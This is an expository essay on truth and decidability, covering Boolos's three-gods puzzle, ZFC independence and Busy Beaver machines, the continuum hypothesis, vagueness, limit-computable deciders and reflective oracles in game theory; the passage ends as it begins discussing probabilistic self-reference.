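In 1996 the logician George Boolos published what he called the hardest logic puzzle ever, in which unanswerable questions turn out to be useful. Three gods, A, B and C, are True, False and Random in some order. True always tells the truth, False always lies, and Random tosses a hidden coin to decide which to do. You have to identify the gods with three yes-or-no questions, each addressed to one god. The gods understand English but answer "da" or "ja", and you do not know which means "yes".

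Rabern and Rabern (2008), in *A simple solution to the hardest logic puzzle ever*, remove most of the difficulty by replacing a question q with "If I asked you q in your current mental state, would you say 'ja'?" The god then says "ja" exactly when the correct answer to q is "yes". Suppose "ja" means "yes", you are talking to False, and the correct answer to q is "yes". If you asked him q directly, he would lie and say "da". When you ask whether he would say "ja", he lies about that too and says "ja", so the two lies cancel out. If "ja" means "no", the change of meaning cancels out in the same way. Even Random gives a useful answer, because his coin makes him either a truth-teller or a liar for the whole question.

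The puzzle is therefore no harder than one with three truthful gods who answer in English, whom Rabern and Rabern call Zephyr, Eurus and Aeolus. There are six possible arrangements, and two yes-or-no answers can distinguish only four, so you seem to need three questions.

But Boolos's rules do not exclude questions such as "Will you answer this question with the word that means 'no' in your language?" True cannot answer this truthfully, so for him it works like the liar sentence. In Rabern and Rabern's version, the infallible god's head explodes when he is asked it. False can give either answer, because both are lies, so for him the question works like the truth-teller sentence.

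An exploding head is a third possible outcome, and two questions with three outcomes each can distinguish up to nine cases. In the simpler puzzle, you ask A whether at least one of these two statements is true:

- B is Eurus.
- B is Zephyr, and you will answer "no" to this question.

| Who B is | What happens |
|---|---|
| Eurus | The first statement is true, so A answers "yes". |
| Aeolus | Both statements are false, so A answers "no". |
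| Zephyr | Only "you will answer 'no'" is left to decide, so A cannot answer, and A's head explodes. |

You now know who B is. If B is Zephyr, you can ask B whether C is Eurus, and the answer identifies A and C. The other two cases work the same way. To solve Boolos's original puzzle, Rabern and Rabern put the first question inside their "would you say 'ja'?" device. They also give the whole question a name, because "this question" would otherwise refer only to the inner part.

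As with Jones's remark about Nixon, whether A can answer depends on the facts, here on who B is, and not on the wording. The exploding head is also more useful than a reply of "neither". If A replied "neither" when B was Zephyr, the reply would be false, because A would not have answered "no" and so "no" would have been the true answer. You can still learn from an explosion, and it cannot be false because it is not a statement.

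Some authors object that this is not the puzzle Boolos had in mind. The draft *All Solutions to the Hardest Logic Puzzle Ever* allows only questions that have a correct answer for any god in any circumstances, and also makes Random's answers truly random. *Boolos' Hardest Logic Puzzle Ever in its purest form* (2018) argues that no absolute solution uses fewer than three questions. If every question must have a correct answer, the counting argument is sound again, so two questions are not enough. But the restriction also rules out the question to A when B is Eurus or Aeolus, even though A could answer it truthfully in those cases.

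## Statements whose truth value is disputed

The liar sentence seems to lack a truth value because of what it states about truth. Some statements of ordinary mathematics raise a similar doubt because nobody can prove or refute them. A statement is independent of a set of axioms if those axioms neither prove nor refute it. An independent statement can still have a truth value, and for one statement about a Turing machine, the truth value can even be inferred from its independence.

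### A machine that searches for a contradiction

ZFC (Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice) is the standard set of axioms for set theory, and almost all ordinary mathematics can be proved in it. Let M be a Turing machine that goes through all proofs in ZFC and stops if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, there is no such proof, so M runs forever. But ZFC cannot prove that M runs forever, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent ZFC cannot prove its own consistency.

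Even if ZFC is consistent, it might prove the false statement that M stops, though hardly any mathematician expects it to. If it doesn't prove that statement, "M stops" is independent of ZFC.

Anyone who knows that this statement is independent of ZFC can work out whether M stops. If M stopped, ZFC could prove it by going through the run step by step. Since ZFC does not prove it, M never stops. By the same reasoning, any program p runs forever if "p stops" is independent of ZFC. A proof that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of ZFC would therefore show that the conjecture is true, because ZFC could use any counterexample to refute it. The proof would need some assumption beyond ZFC, such as ZFC's consistency. Otherwise, the whole argument could be carried out in ZFC, which would then prove the conjecture.

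Suppose a machine M searches for a contradiction in the ZFC axioms of set theory and stops only if it finds one. The question "Does M stop?" has a definite answer, which is "yes" if ZFC is inconsistent and "no" if it is consistent. The evidence for "no" is that mathematicians have used these axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction.

In May 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built the first explicit machine of this kind, with 7,910 states. They thought that listing proofs would take too many states, so their machine looks for a counterexample to a statement about graphs. They relied on Harvey Friedman's result linking this statement to the consistency of a theory stronger than ZFC. Friedman has not published the proof. Stefan O'Rear then built a machine that does list proofs and has only 748 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* reports Andrew Wade's 432-state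 machine of August 2025 and four further records between 11 and 21 October 2026, three of them set with help from AI models. The last, by Vladimir Reshetnikov, has 215 states.

Wade saved states by leaving out the axioms of choice and regularity, since the remaining theory is consistent exactly when ZFC is. theHigherGeometer (2026) reports an even smaller machine, with 192 states, that searches for a contradiction in a different set theory called New Foundations. ZFC can prove that New Foundations is consistent, so it can also prove that this machine never stops.

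ZFC can settle whether each five-state Turing machine halts. The proof of BB(5) is written in Coq, which is in some respects stronger than set theory, but according to BusyBeaverWiki the proof uses only techniques available in set theory. The smallest machine whose halting ZFC cannot settle therefore has at least 6 states, and it has at most 215. Aaronson conjectures that it has at most 20.

It follows that if ZFC proves no falsehoods about programs, it cannot prove the value of BB(215). *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* (Michel, 2004) points out that ZFC cannot prove any upper bound either. With such a bound, ZFC could prove that the 215-state machine never stops. Basic arithmetic with the true value of BB(215) as an extra axiom proves that ZFC is consistent.

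### The continuum hypothesis

Two sets have the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. The even numbers have the same size as the whole numbers, because we can pair each n with 2n. In 1874 Georg Cantor proved that no such pairing exists between the whole numbers and the real numbers, so there are more real numbers. The continuum hypothesis is that no infinite set of real numbers has a size between those of the whole numbers and the real numbers. David Hilbert put it first on his list of open problems in 1900.

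In 1938 Kurt Gödel proved that ZFC cannot refute the continuum hypothesis if ZFC is consistent. He started from any universe of sets that satisfies ZFC and kept only the sets that one can define, stage by stage, from sets already obtained. This smaller universe still satisfies ZFC, and the continuum hypothesis is true in it. In 1963 Paul Cohen proved that ZFC cannot prove the hypothesis either. His method, called forcing, adds new real numbers to a universe and can add so many that some infinite set is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers.

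The continuum hypothesis is independent of ZFC, like "M stops", but its independence does not reveal whether it is true. If M stopped, ZFC could prove it by checking the finite run, so the independence of "M stops" shows that M never stops. No finite check could confirm or refute the continuum hypothesis, which is a claim about all sets of real numbers. *Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic* (2015) distinguishes the problem "Prove the continuum hypothesis in ZFC", which Cohen showed has no solution, from the question of whether the hypothesis is true.

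Gödel thought that the continuum hypothesis has a truth value and that ZFC is too weak to determine it. He proposed adding "large cardinal" axioms, which assert that certain enormous infinite sets exist. The best argument for his view is that these axioms worked well elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis* explains that they settled many other questions independent of ZFC, including, in a sense that logicians can make precise, all those simpler than the continuum hypothesis. But they cannot settle the hypothesis itself, because forcing can make it true or false while leaving the large cardinals in place.

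Large cardinal axioms imply that no set definable in certain general ways has a size strictly between that of the integers and that of the real numbers. This is weaker evidence for the continuum hypothesis than it seems. The set theorist Donald Martin objected that definable sets are untypical, because they have a regularity property that, by the axiom of choice, some other sets lack.

The American set theorist W. Hugh Woodin argued on other grounds between 1999 and 2004 that the continuum hypothesis is false, and from 2010 onwards he developed a very different argument that it is true. The later argument relies on a candidate for the whole universe of sets, called Ultimate L, which would be as orderly as Gödel's small universe and still have room for large cardinals. The continuum hypothesis is true in Ultimate L. Whether the construction works is a precise mathematical question, which is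 some progress. A sceptic can reply that a successful construction would show only that one universe is especially orderly, and that Woodin's change of mind shows that the evidence is far from conclusive.

According to *More than a Decade in the Set-Theoretic Multiverse* (2025), people often take ZFC to describe a single intuitive conception of set. Hamkins, in *The Set-Theoretic Multiverse*, argues instead that there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe, and that the continuum hypothesis is true in some universes and false in others. On this view, mathematicians have already answered the question of whether the hypothesis is true, because they know in detail how it behaves across universes. Forcing leads from any universe to one where it is true and to another where it is false. Hamkins's best argument is that set theorists have worked in both kinds of universe for decades,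 so they would see a new axiom that implied the hypothesis as a description of some of the universes they know, not as an obvious truth about all sets.

The usual reply is that a universe isn't as good as any other just because it exists. If ZFC is consistent, it also has universes in which M "stops", but few people conclude that the question about M has no single answer. Hamkins is one of the few willing to extend the view to arithmetic.

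Solomon Feferman, an American logician, held that the continuum hypothesis is not a definite problem. We can generate the whole numbers by starting at 0 and repeatedly adding 1, but nothing similar explains what "all sets of real numbers" includes. *A transcendental view on the continuum* (2015) describes Feferman's conclusion that the continuum is not a definite mathematical object.

Feferman also proposed using ordinary logic for definite collections and intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is true or false, for the rest. As a test, he conjectured that a certain set theory built this way does not prove "the continuum hypothesis is true or it is not". *Indefiniteness in semi-intuitionistic set theories* (2014) proves the conjecture. However, the result depends on which collections are treated as definite. In this theory, the set of all real numbers is definite,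 but the set of all sets of real numbers is not. If the latter were also definite, ordinary logic would apply to the hypothesis and the theory would prove the "or" statement immediately. The theorem therefore makes Feferman's position precise but gives someone who disagrees no new reason to accept it. John Steel, another set theorist, objected in 2004 that taking the position seriously would mean giving up good mathematics for the sake of a vague philosophical idea.

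If Gödel is right, the continuum hypothesis is either true or false, and a truth oracle would answer "yes" or "no" when asked about it. If Hamkins is right, the answer depends on which universe of sets the question refers to. If Feferman is right, the hypothesis has no definite truth value, so the oracle could not truthfully give either answer.

### Numbers beyond all ordinary numbers

Feferman held that every statement of arithmetic is true or false but some statements about sets are neither. Many people share this middle position. It is tenable only if the whole numbers are definite, and nonstandard models are the main reason to doubt that they are.

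A model of some axioms is a structure in which all of them are true. Gödel proved in 1929 that every consistent set of axioms of first-order logic has a model. We can add to the axioms of arithmetic infinitely many axioms about a new number c: c is greater than 0, c is greater than 1, c is greater than 2, and so on. A proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of all these axioms, and the ordinary numbers make any finite selection true if c is chosen large enough. The whole set is therefore consistent, so it has a model, in which c is greater than every ordinary number.

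Such a model is called nonstandard. It contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by numbers larger than all of these, such as c − 1, c, c + 1 and 2c. It has no smallest nonstandard number, because subtracting 1 from any nonstandard number gives a smaller one.

If ZFC is consistent, it does not prove that M runs forever, so ZFC together with "M stops" is consistent and has a model. In that model, some number k counts the steps M takes before stopping. ZFC proves that M is still running after a million steps, so k cannot be a million, and the same argument rules out every other ordinary number. So k is nonstandard. The "proof" of 0 = 1 that M finds in the model also has a nonstandard length, so no one could write it down, even with unlimited time and paper.

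Stopping means stopping after finitely many steps, so these models misrepresent M if "finitely many" has a definite meaning. However, no axioms stated in first-order logic can give it one. Even if we took every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom, the construction with c would still work. Defining a whole number as one that we can reach from 0 by adding 1 finitely many times doesn't help, because "finitely many times" means "n times for some whole number n", and in a nonstandard model, c is such an n.

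In the 1990s the philosopher Hartry Field suggested that physics might fix the meaning of "finite", which the axioms cannot do. Suppose that time goes on forever and that only finitely many seconds separate any two moments. "Finite" could then mean "no more numerous than the ticks of a clock between two moments", which would exclude nonstandard numbers without a further definition. Field thought that if time is not like this, some statements of arithmetic that our axioms leave open may have no definite truth value. Critics object that the assumption about time already uses the word "finitely". Field can answthat the assumption only has to be true and doesn't have to explain the word. Still, it would be odd if the answer to "Does M ever stop?" depended on cosmology.

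### Satisfaction is not absolute

Another dispute is over whether arithmetical truth must be definite if the whole numbers are. Feferman thought so, calling the conception of the whole numbers completely clear, "and thence all arithmetical statements are definite". Hamkins and Yang (2013), in *Satisfaction is not absolute*, object to this inference. They prove that two models of ZFC can have exactly the same whole numbers, with the same addition and multiplication, and still differ in which sentences of arithmetic are true.

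Their direct proof starts from a countable model with nonstandard numbers. In this model, some "sentences" of arithmetic have nonstandard length, and the model's own definition of truth makes each of them true or false. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic defines which ones are true. Hamkins and Yang use this to find two of these sentences, σ and τ, whose code numbers share every property that an ordinary formula can express, although σ is true in the model and τ is false. Some rearrangement of the model's numbers therefore preserves sums and products and moves τ to σ. The second model is a copy of the first, relabelled using this rearrangement. It has the same numbers, but σ takes the place that τ had, so σ is false in the second model.

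In a variant, two models can have all the same numbers and sums and still differ on a product, so that a × b = c in one and not in the other. This is possible because no formula that uses only addition can define multiplication.

Hamkins and Yang conclude that the definiteness of arithmetical truth is an extra commitment that needs its own justification. They argue that objecting to their models as nonstandard would beg the question, because the objection assumes that "standard" is definite. Roman Kossak, a specialist in models of arithmetic, objected that σ changes its meaning between the models, since it plays τ's role from the first model in the second. Hamkins and Yang answer that σ has the same grammatical structure in both and therefore the same meaning. They also cite an example by Jim Schmerl in which no symmetry connects the two versions of truth.

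Their theorem refutes Feferman's inference if "definite" means "the same in every model with these numbers". But it gives no example that anyone could write down. As Hamkins and Yang explain, every arithmetical sentence of ordinary finite length, including Goldbach's conjecture and "M stops", has the same truth value in any two models with the same numbers. Truth values differ only for sentences whose length is a nonstandard number, which the models count as finite although it is not finite in the ordinary sense. So the argument adds little to the doubt about "finite" that nonstandard models had already raised.

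### The case for definite arithmetic

Aaronson defends the realist view that every statement of arithmetic is true or false. Nobody doubts that BB(2) is 6 and BB(3) is 21, whatever axioms or models we choose, so he challenges opponents of realism to say at which n BB(n) stops being a definite number. If there is a fact about BB(1000), there is also a fact about whether ZFC is consistent.

Someone who identifies truth with provability in ZFC can say that definiteness ends at the first n for which ZFC cannot prove the value, which is somewhere between 6 and 215. But this boundary moves when we add axioms. If we added ZFC's consistency as an axiom, whether M halts would become definite, although M itself would not have changed. Another possible answer is that definiteness fades gradually, as tallness does.

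A stronger argument for realism is that the doubt undermines itself. A proof is a finite text, so a claim such as "ZFC does not prove the continuum hypothesis" is a statement of arithmetic about finite texts. If "finite" had no definite meaning, there would be no definite fact about what ZFC proves or which statements are independent of it. Someone who considers the continuum hypothesis indefinite because ZFC neither proves nor refutes it is therefore relying on a definite fact of arithmetic. A full pluralist such as Hamkins can accept that provability varies too, but most people would find this hard to accept, and nonstandard models alone give them little reason to.

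The halting theorem holds either way. It has a short, ordinary proof and is true in every model of ZFC, including those in which M halts.

### What intuitionists deny about halting

Intuitionists hold that a mathematical statement is true only if there is a proof of it, and that proving "A or B" means giving a method that yields a proof of A or a proof of B. They accept that every five-state machine stops or does not stop, because the bbchallenge project's programs determine which. They do not assert this of Antihydra, because nobody has been able to prove that it stops or that it does not.

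*Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic* treats the statements of this logic as problems to solve and warns against confusing them with yes-or-no questions. Solving "A or not A" requires either solving A or proving that A has no solution. A person can decline to claim a general solution to this problem without claiming that A lacks a truth value.

Some constructive mathematicians, notably the Russian school around Andrey Markov, go further and adopt an axiom called Church's thesis. Under this axiom, if every whole number n is related in some given way to a number m, then a single program computes such an m from each n. This axiom is distinct from the Church–Turing thesis, which concerns what people can work out by rule.

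With this axiom, constructive mathematicians can refute the claim that every program stops or does not stop. If the claim were true, then for every program p there would be a number m that is 1 if p stops and 0 if it does not. By the axiom, some program would compute m from p and so decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

In intuitionistic logic, the statement "not every program either stops or runs forever" does not imply that some program does neither, as it would in ordinary logic. Even intuitionists can prove that no such program exists, because it is contradictory for a program to neither stop nor fail to stop. An ordinary mathematician can also accept the statement by reading "every program either stops or runs forever" to mean that a single program can determine which happens in every case. The statement is then the familiar theorem that halting is undecidable.

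The axiom is optional, and L. E. J. Brouwer, the Dutch founder of intuitionism, did not adopt it. Without it, intuitionistic arithmetic is consistent with the claim that every program either stops or does not stop. So the constructive view is no reason for a truth oracle to answer "neither" when asked whether a program stops.

### Heaps

Outside mathematics, vague words are a more familiar source of doubt about truth values. A million grains of sand can form a heap, but one grain cannot. Suppose we ask a truth oracle whether each number of grains in between can form a heap. If it always answers "yes" or "no", its answer must first change at some number, but no English speaker can say which.

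Epistemicists hold that the boundary exists but that we do not know where it is. If they are right, and the boundary lies below a thousand grains, ten questions to the oracle would find it. Timothy Williamson's *Vagueness* (1994), the fullest defence of the view, also explains our ignorance. The boundary depends on how people use the word "heap", and a slight difference in their use would have moved it. Suppose the boundary is at 50 grains. Someone who believes that 50 grains make a heap is right, but a difference in use too small for them to notice would have made them wrong, so they do not know that 50 grains make a heap. The view keeps ordinary logic intact, but many people cannot believe that our loose use of "heap" determines one exact number.

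Supervaluationists, following Kit Fine's 1975 work, hold that the way people use a vague word leaves several boundaries acceptable. They count a sentence as true if it is true on all of these boundaries, false if false on all of them, and otherwise neither. The version below has only three acceptable boundaries.

| Sentence | Heap from 40 grains | Heap from 50 | Heap from 60 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
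| "30 grains make a heap." | false | false | false | false |
| "45 grains make a heap." | true | false | false | neither |
| "70 grains make a heap." | true | true | true | true |
| "45 grains make a heap or they do not." | true | true | true | true |

In Kripke's construction with Kleene's rules, the last sentence would be unsettled, because both of its parts are. Here it is true, and so is every other law of ordinary logic. The drawback is that "there is an exact number of grains at which heaps begin" is also true, although "heaps begin at n grains" is not true for any particular n.

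An oracle that followed this theory would answer "neither" for 45 grains. But it would switch from "no" to "neither" at exactly 40 grains and from "neither" to "yes" at exactly 60, so the theory replaces one implausibly sharp boundary with two. Supervaluationists usually respond that "acceptable boundary" is also vague. That is plausible, but then for some numbers it is also unclear whether "neither" is correct. An engineer could avoid this problem by allowing only questions in exact terms, such as "Are there at least 50 grains?"

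### Tomorrow's sea battle

Aristotle discussed a different kind of case in *On Interpretation*, the prediction that there will be a sea battle tomorrow. If the prediction is already true, the argument goes, nothing can prevent the battle, and if it is already false, nothing can bring the battle about. So if every prediction is already true or false, whatever happens is inevitable, and deliberation is pointless. On the traditional reading, Aristotle avoided this conclusion by denying that the prediction is true or false yet, while insisting that there either will or will not be a battle.

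The argument contains a mistake. It is necessary that if it is true that there will be a battle, then there will be one, but it does not follow that the battle itself is necessary. A prediction can be true today because of what people freely do tomorrow, just as a report can be true because of what they did yesterday. Finding this mistake does not show that the future is settled, and someone may still hold on other grounds that there is no fact about the battle yet.

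The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz worked out a logic for this view in 1920. His example was the statement that he would be in Warsaw at noon on 21 December of the following year. Such a statement has the value 1/2, between 0 for false and 1 for true. For "not", "and" and "or", his rules match Kleene's strong rules, with 1/2 in place of "unsettled". "There will be a battle or there will not" therefore has the value 1/2, which Aristotle would have rejected. So does "there will be a battle and there will not", although no possible future makes it true. In 1970, Richmond Thomason applied supervaluation to the possible futures, which gives better results. The "or" sentence is true, the "and" sentence is false, and only the prediction that there will be a battle is neither.

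Suppose a truth oracle is asked today, "Will there be a sea battle tomorrow?", and the present state of the world leaves both outcomes open. If predictions are already true or false, one of the two answers is correct, but the oracle would need information from the future to be sure of giving it. If Aristotle was right that such predictions are not yet true or false, neither answer is correct today, even if the oracle says "yes" and the battle takes place.

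## Oracles that may stay silent, err or answer at random

The proof that no program decides halting applies only to a decider that always answers, is never wrong and gives a fixed "yes" or "no". If a decider lacks one of these properties, the contradiction disappears, but a user can conclude less from each answer.

### Silence

Suppose that a program H is never wrong about halting but sometimes runs forever without answering. H's own text is enough to build a program on which it has to stay silent:

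```
c(p):
    wait for the answer of H(p, p)
    if the answer is "no":
        stop
    else:
        loop forever
```

When c runs on its own text, it stops if H answers "no" and loops if H answers "yes", so either answer would be wrong. Since H is never wrong, it never answers, and c waits forever. We therefore know that c does not stop on its own text, although H never reports this.

We can add this case to H. Let H1 answer "no" when asked whether c stops on its own text, and otherwise do what H does. H1 is never wrong either, and it answers one more question than H. But the same construction applied to H1 gives a program c1 that never stops on its own text, and H1 stays silent on that case. Adding it gives H2, which stays silent on another program c2, and so on.

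A single program can make all these additions, because a fixed rule produces each new case from the one before. It recognises any program in the series c, c1, c2, … and answers "no". But this program is also never wrong, so it too stays silent on some case, and the additions start again.

Turing studied extensions of this kind in his 1938 thesis, for formal theories instead of deciders. He showed that for every program that runs forever, some series of additions leads to a theory that proves the program never stops. However, his method encodes this fact in the description of the series, so we would already have to know that the program runs forever to choose the right description.

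According to an essay in Inference, the American logician Emil Post wrote in 1941 that the mathematician is much more than a clever being, because once someone has built a logic machine, we can prove a theorem that it does not prove. But as with Rucker's truth machine, our proof assumes that the machine is never wrong, and a program can use the same assumption, as H1 does.

H can run each program alongside its other work and answer "yes" if the program stops, so it need not miss any that do. A user can trust any answer H gives, but may wait forever for one. No program can compute how long to wait before giving up, just as none can compute an upper bound on BB(n).

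The bbchallenge programs avoid the endless wait by reporting "unknown" after a finite time. But any such decider reports "unknown" for some programs that stop. One such program runs the decider on itself, loops forever if the answer is "yes" and stops otherwise. Both "yes" and "no" would be wrong, so the decider has to report "unknown", and the program then stops.

### Answers that may change

Another kind of machine always displays an answer but may replace it later. Putnam's *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski* (1965) describes a machine that changes its answer only finitely many times and always ends with the right one. The machine does not indicate which answer is the last. Gold's *Limiting recursion*, in the same journal issue, describes machines that produce an endless series of guesses, and calls a problem solved in the limit if all the guesses after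 some point are the same and correct.

A machine can easily solve the halting problem if it may change its answer and only its last answer counts. The machine displays "never stops", runs the program, and changes the display to "stops" if the program stops. The contrary program from the halting proof cannot make the last answer wrong. If it reacts to "never stops" by stopping, the display changes to "stops", which is correct. If it waits for confirmation that the answer is final, it waits forever, and "never stops" is correct.

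Other questions can take more changes of answer. To find out whether p stops while r runs forever, a machine starts with "no", switches to "yes" if p stops, and returns to "no" if r stops later. To find BB(n), it can run all n-state machines side by side and display the length of the longest finished run so far. Similarly, the record for five-state machines set in 1989 was correct, but nobody knew it was final until 2024.

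Putnam proved that trial and error solves exactly the problems that a program with a halting oracle can decide. With the oracle, we can ask whether a machine's answer ever changes after its first step, after its second, and so on. Each of these is a halting question, and when the oracle first replies "no", the machine's answer at that step is final. Conversely, an ordinary program can imitate a program that consults the oracle. It guesses the oracle's answers in rounds, as described earlier, and eventually settles on the right result.

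The diagonal argument therefore also applies one level up, to trial-and-error machines. No such machine can settle on the right answer for every program when asked whether that program prints infinitely many digits. Nor can one predict the final answers of all trial-and-error machines. If it could, reversing each of its answers would produce another trial-and-error machine, and the prediction about that machine when given its own text would be wrong.

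Trial and error solves the same problems as a halting oracle, but its answers are much less useful. "Stops" is final as soon as it appears, while "never stops" is always provisional. Someone with a deadline cannot rely on "never stops", and no program can compute how long to wait before trusting it. Putnam calls the method "empirical", since anyone who always trusts the latest answer makes finitely many mistakes and ends up right without ever being sure of it.

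If the number of changes has a fixed limit, an answer is certainly final once the machine has made that many changes. Putnam showed that the problems solvable with such a limit are exactly those we can build from finitely many semi-decidable ones using "and", "or" and "not". The question about p and r is one such problem, with a limit of two changes.

### Oracles that answer at random

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, kept the demand for a prompt answer and gave up the demand for a fixed one. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. Each question names a program M and a fraction p between 0 and 1. If M is certain to stop with output 0 or 1, the oracle follows these rules:

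- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is "above".
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the answer is "below".
- If the probability is exactly p, either answer is allowed, and the oracle may choose between them at random.

The oracle makes a fresh random choice each time, so in the last case the same question can get different answers.

A halting oracle can only handle programs that do not consult it. A reflective oracle also has to deal with this one:

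```
M:
    ask whether M outputs 1 with probability above or below 1/2
    if the answer is "above":
        output 0
    else:
        output 1
```

| Probability that M outputs 1 | Required answer | What M then does |
|---|---|---|
| more than 1/2 | "above" | always outputs 0 |
| less than 1/2 | "below" | always outputs 1 |
| exactly 1/2 | either | outputs 1 whenever the answer is "below" |

The first two rows lead to contradictions. The last row is consistent if the oracle answers "below" exactly half the time, so every reflective oracle has to do this. If M asked about 3/10 instead of 1/2, the oracle would have to answer "above" 70% of the time, and M would then output 1 with probability 3/10.

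A program that asks the same question and outputs 1 on "above" resembles the truth-teller sentence. The oracle can always answer "above", always answer "below", or answer each half the time, and all three are consistent. There are therefore many reflective oracles, which answer such questions differently.

If a program is certain to stop with 0 or 1, the user can find the probability that it outputs 1 as precisely as they like. They ask about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and keep halving the range, which is less than a thousandth wide after ten questions. But no number of questions can show that the probability is exactly 1/2. The oracle also doesn't predict what M will output on a particular run, because M's own question gets a separate random answer. If M could see the user's answer and act against it, the prediction would be wrong, as with the contrary lamp.

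### Why reflective oracles exist

Let a be the probability that the oracle answers "above" to M's question, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If a is less than 1/2, M outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, so the rules require a to be 1. If a is greater than 1/2, they require a to be 0. If a is 1/2, they allow any value from 0 to 1, including 1/2.

An election forecast may have no fixed point if the voters' reaction jumps. The rules for the oracle also jump, from 1 to 0, but the oracle can randomise at the jump, so every value in between is allowed there too. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem covers rules like this, which can allow a set of values instead of just one. It guarantees a value that belongs to its own allowed set, under three conditions. The possible values must form a suitable closed and bounded region. Each allowed set must be non-empty and contain everything between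 any two of its members. Finally, if a sequence of values and their allowed responses approaches a limiting pair, that pair must be allowed too.

Fallenstein and colleagues have to satisfy the rules for all programs at once, so they use a version of the theorem for infinitely many dimensions. They consider lists that contain a probability for every question and every program, including programs partway through a run. A program's probability of outputting 1 must equal its probability one step later. If that step is a coin toss or a question to the oracle, the program's current probability must equal the average over the possible results. A list that satisfies all these conditions describes a reflective oracle. The theorem proves that such a list exists but gives no method for finding one.

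### Reflective oracles and halting

The oracle has more freedom when a program may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle may treat it as outputting 1 with any probability from 0.3 to 0.5. In effect, the oracle divides the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs, and the user does not learn that the program might never stop.

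Because of this freedom, a reflective oracle can't reliably tell us whether a program halts. We can ask it about a program that runs p and outputs 1 if p halts. If p halts, the oracle has to treat the output as certain to be 1, but it may also do so if p never halts.

Some reflective oracles do contain the answers, since the rules allow them to treat the output as 1 when p stops and as 0 when it does not. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note more generally in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that any probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle. But a user who knows only that an oracle is reflective cannot tell whether its answers about programs that never stop carry any information.

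*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs a reflective oracle by trial and error. At stage k, the method assigns trial probabilities, in multiples of 1/2^k, to the oracle's answers to the first k questions. It then runs the relevant programs for k steps to check whether the assignment has already broken a rule. If not, it looks for a finer assignment that also covers the next question. If it finds none, it goes back and tries another. Each stage has only finitely many options, and the existence theorem guarantees that some sequence of assignments never fails, so the search eventually settles on one.

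An ordinary computer can therefore approximate this oracle, but the user never knows whether the current probabilities will survive the next stage.

The construction also shows that no single program can decide halting with every reflective oracle. Such a program would work with the oracle that Leike and colleagues constructed, whose answers are the ones a trial-and-error process settles on. Correct answers about halting are enough to work out where that process settles, so a program could calculate how the oracle answers a question about the program itself and do the opposite. The program's output would be certain, so the oracle would have to answer correctly with certainty, but the program would make that answer wrong.

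### Players who predict each other

Fallenstein and colleagues wanted to describe players who can reason about opponents as powerful as themselves. In the game of Matching Pennies, players A and B each choose heads or tails. A wins if the choices match, and B wins if they differ. Suppose both players are ordinary programs and each has the other's text. If each runs the other to see what it will do, neither finishes. They can't both predict correctly either, because one of them always has a reason to switch. A halting oracle doesn't help, because each player would have to predict a program that consults the oracle.

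With a reflective oracle, each player can ask which choice is better. Let u be the player's expected gain from heads and v the expected gain from tails, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The player asks about a program that outputs 1 with probability (u − v + 1)/2, which is above 1/2 exactly when heads is better. The player chooses heads if the answer is "above" and tails if it is "below".

If B chose heads more than half the time, the oracle would direct A to heads. B would then do better with tails, so the oracle would direct B to tails, which contradicts the assumption. The same happens if B favours tails. The only consistent result is that both choose heads half the time, which they do by following the oracle's random answers.

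This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that players who choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle leads them to play it. The players here are ordinary programs in a world that may contain other players, whereas game theory usually treats players as special objects outside the physical world.

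Leike and colleagues extended the idea to players who learn. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who know the rules of a repeated game and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. The result requires each player's initial beliefs to contain a "grain of truth", a positive probability for what the others actually do. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class, because a best response is usually harder to compute than the strategies it responds to and so falls outside the class. The class of strategies that programs can compute with a reflective oracle contains the best responses to beliefs about it.

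Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 paper's three authors, write that the paper neither stated nor proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem fully correctly, and they supply one. Players who don't know what game they are playing may never approach an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues describe such players in Matching Pennies, who initially believe that leaving a fixed routine would probably be disastrous and so keep to their routines forever.

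The main weakness is that all players have to consult the same oracle. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and can pass safely only if both keep left or both keep right. One reflective oracle might direct both to the left, and another might direct both to the right. If each driver consults a different one, they crash. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for real players, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture.

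Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction averages the forecasts of all programs, giving shorter programs more weight. This average is harder to compute than the forecasts themselves. Giving the programs an ordinary oracle doesn't help, because averaging their forecasts then requires a stronger oracle. With a reflective oracle, the averaging predictor belongs to the class it averages over. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses this to prove that the predictor can learn a pattern that covers only part of a sequence. For example, if every even-numbered bit repeats the one before, the predictor learns to predict those bits even if no program could generate the others. Solomonoff's original method can fail at this task.

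### Probability in place of truth

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász applied the same fixed-point theorem to truth. By Tarski's theorem, a language like that of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, presents their result as a "loophole". The language can contain a symbol P for the probabilities that a system assigns to the language's own sentences.

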